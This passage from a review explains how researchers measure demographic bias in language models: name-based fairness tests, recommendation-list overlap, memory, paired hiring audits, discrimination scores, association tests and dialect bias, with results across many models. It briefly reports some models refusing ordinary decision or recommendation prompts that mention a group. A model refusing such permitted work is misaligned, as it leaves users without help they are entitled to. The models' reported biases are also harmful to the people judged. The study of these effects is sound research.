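Researchers wrote the requests in these experiments to leave room for bias, and ordinary requests often leave much less. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million real ChatGPT prompts and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory of earlier chats or from a profile the user has written, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

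A second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced each one. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Because answers also vary by chance, the team subtracted the rate at which pairs showed the reverse of a stereotype.

One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, and both get engineering projects otherwise. If we pick one woman and one man at random, there is a 36% chance that she gets education and he gets engineering, which matches the stereotype (0.6 × 0.6), and a 16% chance of the reverse (0.4 × 0.4). The net rate is the difference, 20%. If women and men both got education projects half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate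 would be zero.

On random English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% of pairs for all six models in the study. Rates varied by task, and GPT-3.5's exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from a profile. Before reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher. The team found no significant differences by gender or race in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity.

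The results for race are less reliable. GPT-4o's judgements correlated well with those of human raters for gender (0.86), but less so for comparisons of white users with Asian (0.75), Black (0.67) and Hispanic users (0.34). GPT-4o generally found racial stereotypes less often than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

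The low overall rate is consistent with the salary results because most prompts, such as a request to fix some code, leave little room for stereotyping, and a name is a weaker cue than a stated identity. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, also notes that not everyone shares their name and that other information about users probably affects the answers.

OpenAI still runs a version of this test. The system card for *GPT-5.6*, a 2026 model family, describes more than 600 prompts, each sent after the user gives a name, with GPT-4o again as the judge. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias. It considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the measured rate by ten. The test compares only male and female names. It could also miss new weaknesses, since its prompts were chosen for those of a 2024 model.

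### Comparing two lists

A recommender system selects items such as films, products or jobs for a user, usually based on past choices. To test whether a language model's recommendations change with the user's identity, researchers typically give it the same request twice, once without stating an identity and once stating one, and compare the two lists.

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which *PerFairX* (2025) applies to the top $K$ items:

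$$J = \frac{|R_{\text{neutral}} \cap R_{\text{identity}}|}{|R_{\text{neutral}} \cup R_{\text{identity}}|}$$

It divides the number of items on both lists by the number of different items on either. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Suppose a model suggests these careers to three users with the same interests:

| Rank | No identity | "I am a woman" | "I am a man" |
|---|---|---|---|
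| 1 | Engineer | Nurse | Engineer |
| 2 | Analyst | Teacher | Analyst |
| 3 | Teacher | Analyst | Teacher |
| 4 | Nurse | Librarian | Surveyor |
| 5 | Architect | Social worker | Pilot |

The woman's list and the man's list each share three careers with the neutral list, out of seven different careers in each pair of lists, so both score 3/7, or 0.43. By this measure the model treats the woman and the man equally, although it removed engineering from her list and kept it at the top of his.

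Rank-biased overlap, the measure used in *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), gives more weight to the top of the list. At each depth $d$, it takes the proportion of items that the two lists share so far, $A_d$, and averages these proportions with shrinking weights. A version scaled so that identical lists score 1 is:

$$\text{RBO} = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{K} p^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{K} p^{\,d-1}}$$

A smaller $p$ concentrates the weight nearer the top. The five proportions are 0, 0, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5 for the woman, and 1, 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/5 for the man. With $p$ set to 0.5, she scores 0.15 and he scores 0.97, so the measure detects the difference that Jaccard similarity missed.

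Neither measure shows whether a change follows a stereotype. If the woman's list had begun with "surgeon" instead of "nurse", the top of her list would have differed just as much from the top of the neutral one. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) therefore presents its comparisons as a measure of variation, not of absolute fairness. A low score can also be partly noise, because a model may give different lists when asked the same question twice. That study reduces this noise by using the same random choices for both lists.

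The overlap between lists recommended with and without the user's identity can be low. In *HALF* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.23 and 0.25 in two settings, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.30 and 0.34. For lists of ten, a score of 0.23 means that only about four items stay the same. How much of the change is due to identity depends on how much two neutral lists from the same model would overlap. Refusals also distort the scores, because some small Llama models declined to answer when the prompt mentioned a group, and the resulting empty lists counted as completely different.

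*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) used a different kind of test and found little effect. It measured how well the recommendations suited users and how evenly that quality was spread across groups. Adding sensitive attributes to the prompt generally changed neither, except for one small Mistral model on a music dataset. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can replace most of a playlist with songs the listener likes just as much. Such replacements are more concerning in career recommendations, because the new jobs may pay less.

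Exact matching has another problem with jobs, because it counts "software developer" and "software engineer" as different items. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), which tested job and news recommendations, therefore also compared the lists by meaning. The lists tended to change less when the prompt stated the user's gender than when it stated their age.

### Assistants that remember

In most of these experiments, the request itself contained the identity cue. An assistant with memory can carry over such a cue from an unrelated conversation months earlier. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that users may then get biased advice on pay without mentioning their identity.

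The first direct evidence is milder than that warning suggests. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether stored information makes assistants leave out facts that users need for a decision. The researchers added one line to the assistant's memory saying the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. They predicted this would raise the rate of missing information by at least 10 percentage points in Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini with second-language users, and most of the others were indistinguishable from zero.

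Stored preferences had a clearer effect, which persisted even when they were a small part of a long memory. This could still produce group differences indirectly, with a preference acting as a proxy for group membership. If people who are less confident in English ask for short answers more often, and the assistant remembers the request, they may get less information in every later conversation. However, the experiment measured omissions, and its results may not apply to which jobs or salaries an assistant suggests.

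Developers are also under pressure to make assistants use what they remember. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, marks a sensible but generic suggestion wrong when the user's history supports a more personal one. It also penalises assistants for drawing conclusions the history doesn't support. *PersistBench* (2026) covers overuse of memory, where a stored belief or identity cue influences an answer that should not depend on it.

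### When does tailoring serve the user?

One argument for tailoring recommendations is that a list given with no identity isn't neutral. If Kantharuban and colleagues are right about the default, a model that ignores race gives white users suggestions that suit them, while everyone else has to ask again. A Black student who wants to attend an HBCU gets worse advice from a model that refuses to consider race. Some differences might help people even if they haven't asked for them. *What's in a Name?* gives the hypothetical example of a model that offers more cautious investment advice to racial minorities, who are on average less wealthy and may be less able to absorb losses.

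The case against tailoring recommendations to a user's group is that a group average can be wrong about the individual. Anyone can enjoy Japanese films or volunteer for a charity in a Black neighbourhood. In the investment example, a wealthy Black user would get advice meant for someone poorer. Where people live is especially sensitive in the United States, where discrimination long confined minority residents to certain districts. A model that directs Black users to Black neighbourhoods could help maintain that segregation, even if each suggestion looks reasonable.

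Tailoring can also narrow the options more than the user would want. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities studied, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this narrowness probably arises because models generally tend to repeat the same answers, but a user who asked for places with a Black community still was not shown most of them.

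One proposed rule would let a model use an identity only if the user has disclosed it. This would protect the student who mentioned her volunteering, but not the women in the salary experiment, who had stated their sex and got lower figures. If the defence of those figures is that employers react badly when women ask for more, the model should explain that risk and let the user decide, because a lower number with no explanation costs her money.

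Relevance separates these cases better. A student's race can affect which college she would enjoy, but the value of a job in Denver doesn't depend on the applicant's sex. However, people disagree about what is relevant, and a judgement of relevance may itself rest on a stereotype. Suggesting an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name assumes both the user's ethnicity and their taste in food. In doubtful cases like this, it makes sense to also require that the user has disclosed the trait, or for the model to ask.

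Consent, as companies currently obtain it, is the weakest of the three. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's memory was on unless users turned it off, and that users chose which facts it saved only if they went through them by hand. Even a user who agrees to the feature may want it to use the fact that she is Mexican when she asks for recipes but not when she asks about salaries.

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should at least be open about when identity has influenced a recommendation, but their results show that asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. A developer could run important requests twice, with and without the identity, and show the user both lists. This would take more computing time, and the list made without the identity would still reflect the model's default assumptions, but the user could see which options disappeared when the identity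 was included.

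## How is bias in a model's decisions measured?

Tests of a model's decisions usually apply the equal-treatment baseline, under which changing only an identity cue should not change the result. The methods differ in the cue they vary and the output they measure, which can be a yes or no, the probability of a yes, or a choice between two people. Even with the same baseline, a model that looks fair by one method can look biased by another.

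### From employers to models

The paired audit grew out of studies of human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly assigning each résumé a name typical of Black or white Americans. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the callback rate of around 6.5% for Black names. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. The researchers found little evidence for the rival explanation that employers were reacting to the social class the names suggested.

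Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gender gap was statistically insignificant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, so some companies favoured men and others women. An average over several models or many kinds of job can hide opposing biases in the same way.

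Studies of employers use résumés that differ, because an employer would probably notice two that were identical except for the name. They assign the names at random so that the résumés under each set of names are comparable on average. A model normally carries nothing over between separate conversations, so a researcher can submit the same application twice and change only the name. At a temperature of 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so if the two answers differ, the name is almost certainly the reason.

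### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of audit on 14 models. Their counts for the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, illustrate the method. The model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. It judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level vacancies. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name.

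In 22,628 pairs the model gave both candidates the same answer. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the white-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. Call these last two counts $b$ and $c$, let $a$ be the number of pairs in which it accepted both candidates, and let $n$ be the total. The gap in acceptance rates is then:

$$\frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ points}$$

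Only pairs in which one candidate succeeded and the other failed can produce a gap in success rates. Pairs in which both succeeded raise both rates equally and cancel out, and pairs in which both failed add nothing to either numerator.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between $b$ and $c$. If the race suggested by the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. About 698 would favour the white-coded name, give or take 19 or so. The actual number was 255 higher than that. The test turns this into a single statistic, with a small correction (the 1 in the numerator) because the counts are whole numbers:

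$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt that the imbalance exists. It doesn't show that the imbalance is large, because with this many pairs a gap of about 0.3 points would also have passed the test.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each vacancy supplied four of them, and if the model is unusually sensitive to names for one vacancy, several of its pairs might give uneven results. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled the 6,006 vacancies 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of these gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the finding holds. They also had to allow for the number of models. If 14 unbiased models were each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would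 be about 51%. A standard correction divides the 5% by 14, which lowers the threshold to about 0.36%.

It is less clear how the model compares with human employers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the employers' gap, which Kline and colleagues put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Without that adjustment, the employers' gap was 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. Neither comparison is exact, since the employers and the model judged different applications and may have accepted very different shares of them. A two-point gap matters far more when 5% of applicants get through than when 90% do. The impact ratio accounts for this by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group.

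A gap near zero doesn't prove that names had no influence. Suppose a model favoured the white-coded name in 1,000 pairs and the Black-coded name in another 1,000. It would have a gap of zero and pass McNemar's test, although 2,000 decisions depended on a name. The 443 pairs that went against the overall trend suggest that individual names also affected GPT-3.5's decisions for reasons unrelated to race. Audits should therefore report $b$ and $c$ as well as the gap. The result also applies only to the cue that the researchers varied. In addition, the best-known lists of names were published so long ago that a newer model might recognise the test.

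### The probability of a yes

Recording only a model's yes-or-no answers discards information about how likely each answer was. At a temperature of 0, a model that gives "yes" a 99% probability for one candidate and a 60% probability for an otherwise identical candidate will accept both. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recorded these probabilities instead in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023).

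The team had a language model suggest decisions that people might hand over to AI and write a template for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. They checked the 96 templates by hand and kept 70. The topics included loans, visas, job offers, parole and organ transplants, as well as minor matters such as product returns. In every template, a yes was good for the person being judged. Filling the blanks with each combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 prompts. The team gave these to Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, and recorded the probability that its next token would be "yes".

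They converted each probability to log-odds, the unlimited scale described earlier, and fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates a group's average treatment from its treatment on particular questions. Written out for person $i$ and question $q$, it is:

$$\text{logit}(p_{qi}) = (\beta_0 + u_{0q}) + \sum_k (\beta_k + u_{kq})\,x_{ki} + \varepsilon_{qi}$$

The baseline person is a 60-year-old white man. $\beta_0$ is his average log-odds of getting a yes, and $u_{0q}$ adjusts this for each question, since some get a yes more often than others. Each $x_{ki}$ records a trait, such as 1 for a woman and 0 for anyone else. $\beta_k$ is that trait's average effect over all 70 questions, which Tamkin and colleagues call the discrimination score. $u_{kq}$ is the trait's extra effect on question $q$, and $\varepsilon_{qi}$ is what remains unexplained. If women had a discrimination score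 of 0.3 and an extra effect of −0.4 on visa questions, the model would favour them overall but slightly disfavour them for visas.

A score of 0 means no discrimination on average. A score of 1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. The same score can therefore change many close decisions but hardly any clear ones.

When the prompts stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 gave a yes a higher probability for women, non-binary people and every non-white group than for the baseline. It gave a yes a lower probability for people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues call the higher probabilities positive discrimination and the lower ones negative discrimination. When names implied race and gender instead, the advantage for non-white groups was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. The direction of the differences stayed much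 the same when the team rewrote the prompts in six other styles, though emotional wording made the differences larger and formal bullet points made them smaller.

The team could only guess at the cause of the positive discrimination. The people who rated answers during post-training may have had different preferences from the average American, or the model may have overgeneralised from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

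This method covers far more kinds of decision than a hiring audit, and it can detect differences in probability too small to change an answer. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because such differences may never affect anyone. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some developers don't provide. It works better for models that answer immediately than for those that reason in writing first, because the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the "yes" appears. The regression had no terms for combinations of race and gender, so it could not detect a penalty that applied only to, say, Black women. The prompts were single paragraphs, much shorter than a real loan file.

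A Japanese paper on stereotypes in yes-or-no questions, *LLMにおける個人特性に基づくステレオタイプの定量的分析手法の提案*, warns that linear models with averaged coefficients may miss non-linear effects of age and understate biases that diverge between racial groups. For example, if a model prefers 60-year-olds and treats people of 20 and 100 equally badly, the best straight line through its answers is flat, which wrongly suggests that it has no age bias. The paper proposes measuring how much and how consistently the answers change as each attribute varies.

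### Word lists and forced choices

By 2024, leading models did well on tests that asked them about groups directly. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the test of biased answers mentioned earlier, and it showed minimal differences between groups on a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such tests were too obvious, so they adapted two methods from psychology and tried them on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

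Their word association test gives the model a list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks it to write one label after each word. Half the words fit the stereotype of one group and half that of the other. For labels $s_a$ and $s_b$ and word sets $X_a$ and $X_b$, the score is:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

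$N(s,X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that received label $s$. The score is 1 when every word follows the stereotype, 0 when there is no association and −1 when every word goes against it.

In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven words, five from the arts or humanities, such as literature, and two from the sciences (biology and chemistry). It wrote "boy" after the other seven, five from the sciences or mathematics and two from the humanities (philosophy and history). The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another answer, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

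The original Implicit Association Test, from psychology, measures how quickly people pair words. The version for models counts the pairings instead, so it can't show whether a model is more or less prejudiced than a person. A high score may also partly reflect a model's knowledge of stereotypes. Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype when it needs to.

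In the second test, the model therefore makes a decision. In one example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of choices that follow the stereotype, and 0.5 is the unbiased result. Across the eight models, both tests showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The effects were weaker for decisions than for word lists, and strongest for race. For instance, GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for secretarial jobs and candidates with white names for executive ones. The models reversed one stereotype by favouring gay candidates. They refused to answer in about a fifth of the decision tests, most often on topics such as weapons and guilt.

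Forcing the model to choose between two people made a large difference. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, it agreed that a woman should study science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. A model can say yes to everyone when asked this way, but when only one of two people can have the better option, even a slight preference determines who gets it. GPT-4 still showed a bias in the single-person version, approving the less desirable option about 85% of the time for people from marginalised groups, compared with 59% for everyone else.

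A forced choice can show which option a model prefers, but it is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. It is also less controlled than a paired audit because the model writes the profiles itself. If the model describes Ben as a manager and Julia as an event planner, the stereotype entered when it wrote the profiles, and its choice of workshop follows from them. Tests with two candidates also have to vary their order, which can affect the answer by itself. But employers often compare applicants with one another, and for them a comparison is more relevant than separate judgements.

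### Dialect in place of a name

Developers can easily test for and correct bias triggered by names and stated identities. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested dialect, a cue that developers had mostly overlooked. Without mentioning race in the prompt, they compared African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with Standard American English. For example, they paired "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

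They called the method matched guise probing, after experiments in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researcher inserts each version of a text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and records the probability of a word like "lazy" coming next. The association of a word $x$ with African American English is the average log ratio over $n$ pairs of texts:

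$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{Standard American English text } i)}$$

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after one version and 0.1% after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or 0.69. A doubling from 20% to 40% would contribute the same amount, so the score measures relative change and can be high for words the model would almost never produce.

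The team used 2,019 tweets with translations, and also ran the test on unmatched tweets because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. They tested 12 versions of five model families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, but the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative.

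Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English slightly less with occupations in general, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. The jobs they linked most closely with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the defendants had been convicted of first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used Standard American English.

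These figures are strong evidence of an association but poor predictions of what would happen in court. A tweet can't justify convicting 62% of people, whatever its dialect, and ten of the 12 versions were older models without the post-training that current chatbots receive. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't fully explain the results. Larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback improved what the models wrote about African Americans but had no significant effect on the hidden associations.

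Newer models show the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes when the text was in African American English.

| Question about the text or its writer | Average difference in points | Models with a difference in this direction |
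|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The figure for professional tone is the hardest to interpret, because many people would consider standard English part of a professional tone. The result for hireability is more troubling, because the two texts in each pair had the same content and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the models. When Törnberg signalled race with names instead, all 19 models rated Black candidates as more hireable than white ones, by an average of 3 points. An audit based only on names would have found a small bias in favour of Black applicants and missed a dialect penalty ten times as large. The size of that penalty probably depends on how many dialect features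 the text contains. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of such features strengthens the stereotypes. A cover letter with only one or two of them might be penalised much less.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) studied dialect using the kind of comparison that Bai and colleagues had used. They asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then side by side. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

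All three models rated the African American English tweets worse even when they rated the two versions of each tweet separately. The effect on ratings of how articulate a tweet was ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Placing the two versions side by side increased the differences on most traits, and for DeepSeek-V3 the effects grew by 52% on average. Some other Llama models showed no consistent increase.

Naming the dialect in the side-by-side prompt made DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model even more biased. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models are more positive when race is explicit. But both results can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues added the name of a dialect to a text already written in it.

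### From an association to a harmful decision

Tests of association matter mainly if they predict a model's decisions about people. To check whether they do, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. A rise from no association to complete association would therefore increase a 50% chance of such a decision to 73%. The true link may be weaker, because GPT-4 had just written out its associations when it made the decision, and the decisions were about the same words as the lists.

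*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in medical decision tasks, where higher scores on association tests predicted more discriminatory choices. All ten models tested showed bias on the association tests, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Written reasoning did not significantly reduce the scores.

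A bias that affects decisions may still do little harm, depending on the decision. The 70 templates in the study by Tamkin and colleagues include granting parole and agreeing to go on a date, and both count equally towards the discrimination score. Aoshima and Akiyama (2026) argue in *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?* that developers should identify the stereotypes likely to lead to negative attitudes or harmful behaviour and deal with those before release. Their method automatically detects stereotypes across many decisions, then assesses which could have such consequences.

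Aoshima and Akiyama tested nine models on 70 yes-or-no questions with no objectively correct answer. Some of the judgements the test flagged matched concerns in earlier research and current law, while other stereotypes appeared in situations that researchers had not examined before. Because the questions have no correct answer, the models' responses can show that two groups fare differently, but not which differences are unacceptable. Aoshima and Akiyama want policymakers and developers to work together on these evaluations, and users to be able to choose a model that fits their values, though this choice would not help job applicants, who don't choose the employer's tool.

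## What do audits of hiring decisions find?

Most language models released since 2024 either show no racial gap when deciding which applicants should get an interview or slightly favour applicants with Black-coded names. The broadest evidence comes from a paired audit of 14 models by Gao and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 model from the earlier worked example, favoured white-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, significantly favoured white-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remain significant after correction for testing 14 models.

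The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two had no detectable gap. The table shows 11 of the 14 models. Positive numbers favour white-coded names or men, and "n.s." marks gaps that chance could explain.

| Model | Released | Applicants accepted in the race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
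|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
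| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Most of these gaps are small compared with the share of applicants accepted. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap, and its impact ratio (the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher) is still about 0.93. But Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of applicants, so its 5.80-point gap means it accepted men at about 79% of the rate for women.

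GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had almost no racial gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The differing answers favoured each group about equally often (1,382 pairs against 1,421). Some of the differences may be noise, because the output of hosted models can vary slightly even at a temperature of 0. Gao and colleagues don't explain why the model accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the vacancies and the prompt were the same.

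The team suggests that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then, as developers improved their methods, back towards it. OpenAI's commercial models fit this account, with racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points. But the newest model in the study, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. The team also reports that models with a larger racial gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the matching direction, which would suggest a common cause. In the published figures, that correlation is about 0.31 with GPT-3.5 Turbo included and −0.07 without it, so it depends on that one old model.

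The audit included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can't show how typical that model was of its generation. The team used one prompt, required a one-word answer and switched off written reasoning in the GPT-5 family. For each vacancy, the prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date, with no description of the work. More realistic prompts may produce larger gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* notes that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, after adding realistic context.

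### Scores and rankings

Employers can also have a model score résumés and set their own cut-off. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models from 2023 and 2024 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, so any consistent difference between groups came from the names. All five models scored women higher than men with comparable qualifications, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

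The team's own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored candidates from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. A test that compared candidates only by race would have found little bias. If the four groups are equal in size, Black candidates average only 0.07 points below white candidates, because the higher scores for Black women partly offset the lower scores for Black men.

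A 0.3-point difference in scores can affect who advances if many applicants score close to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points compared with a white man's, and raise a Black woman's by 1.7 percentage points. The same differences would change few outcomes at a cut-off that nearly everyone passed.

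An older study of rankings, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found a much stronger preference for white names. Language models can help search a large pool of résumés before anyone reads them. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector, with similar vectors for texts with similar content. The software then ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description, which is $v_r \cdot v_d$ for a résumé vector $v_r$ and a job vector $v_d$, both scaled to length 1. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added a name to the top of each résumé, selected the top 10% for each job and checked whether every group appeared equally often among those selected.

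In 27 tests covering three models and nine occupations, White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test. These preferences didn't follow occupational stereotypes. For example, one model favoured women's names for a category of engineering jobs in which women are 15% of the workforce.

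The racial result depends heavily on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models seem to have favoured common names. Real applicants with Black-coded names could still lose out, because their names tend to be rarer. These three models date from 2024 or earlier and had extra training in tasks such as retrieval, so the results are weak evidence of how current chatbots make decisions.

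Including a name on a résumé can also change its rating, whichever group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had a name with copies that didn't. A fast version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a fast version of Claude rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either name. An audit that compares groups only with each other can't detect this effect.

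### Salaries and descriptions

The clearest evidence that models favour men comes from salary estimates. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, researchers turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into 12 applications with the same qualifications and experience, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each application in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

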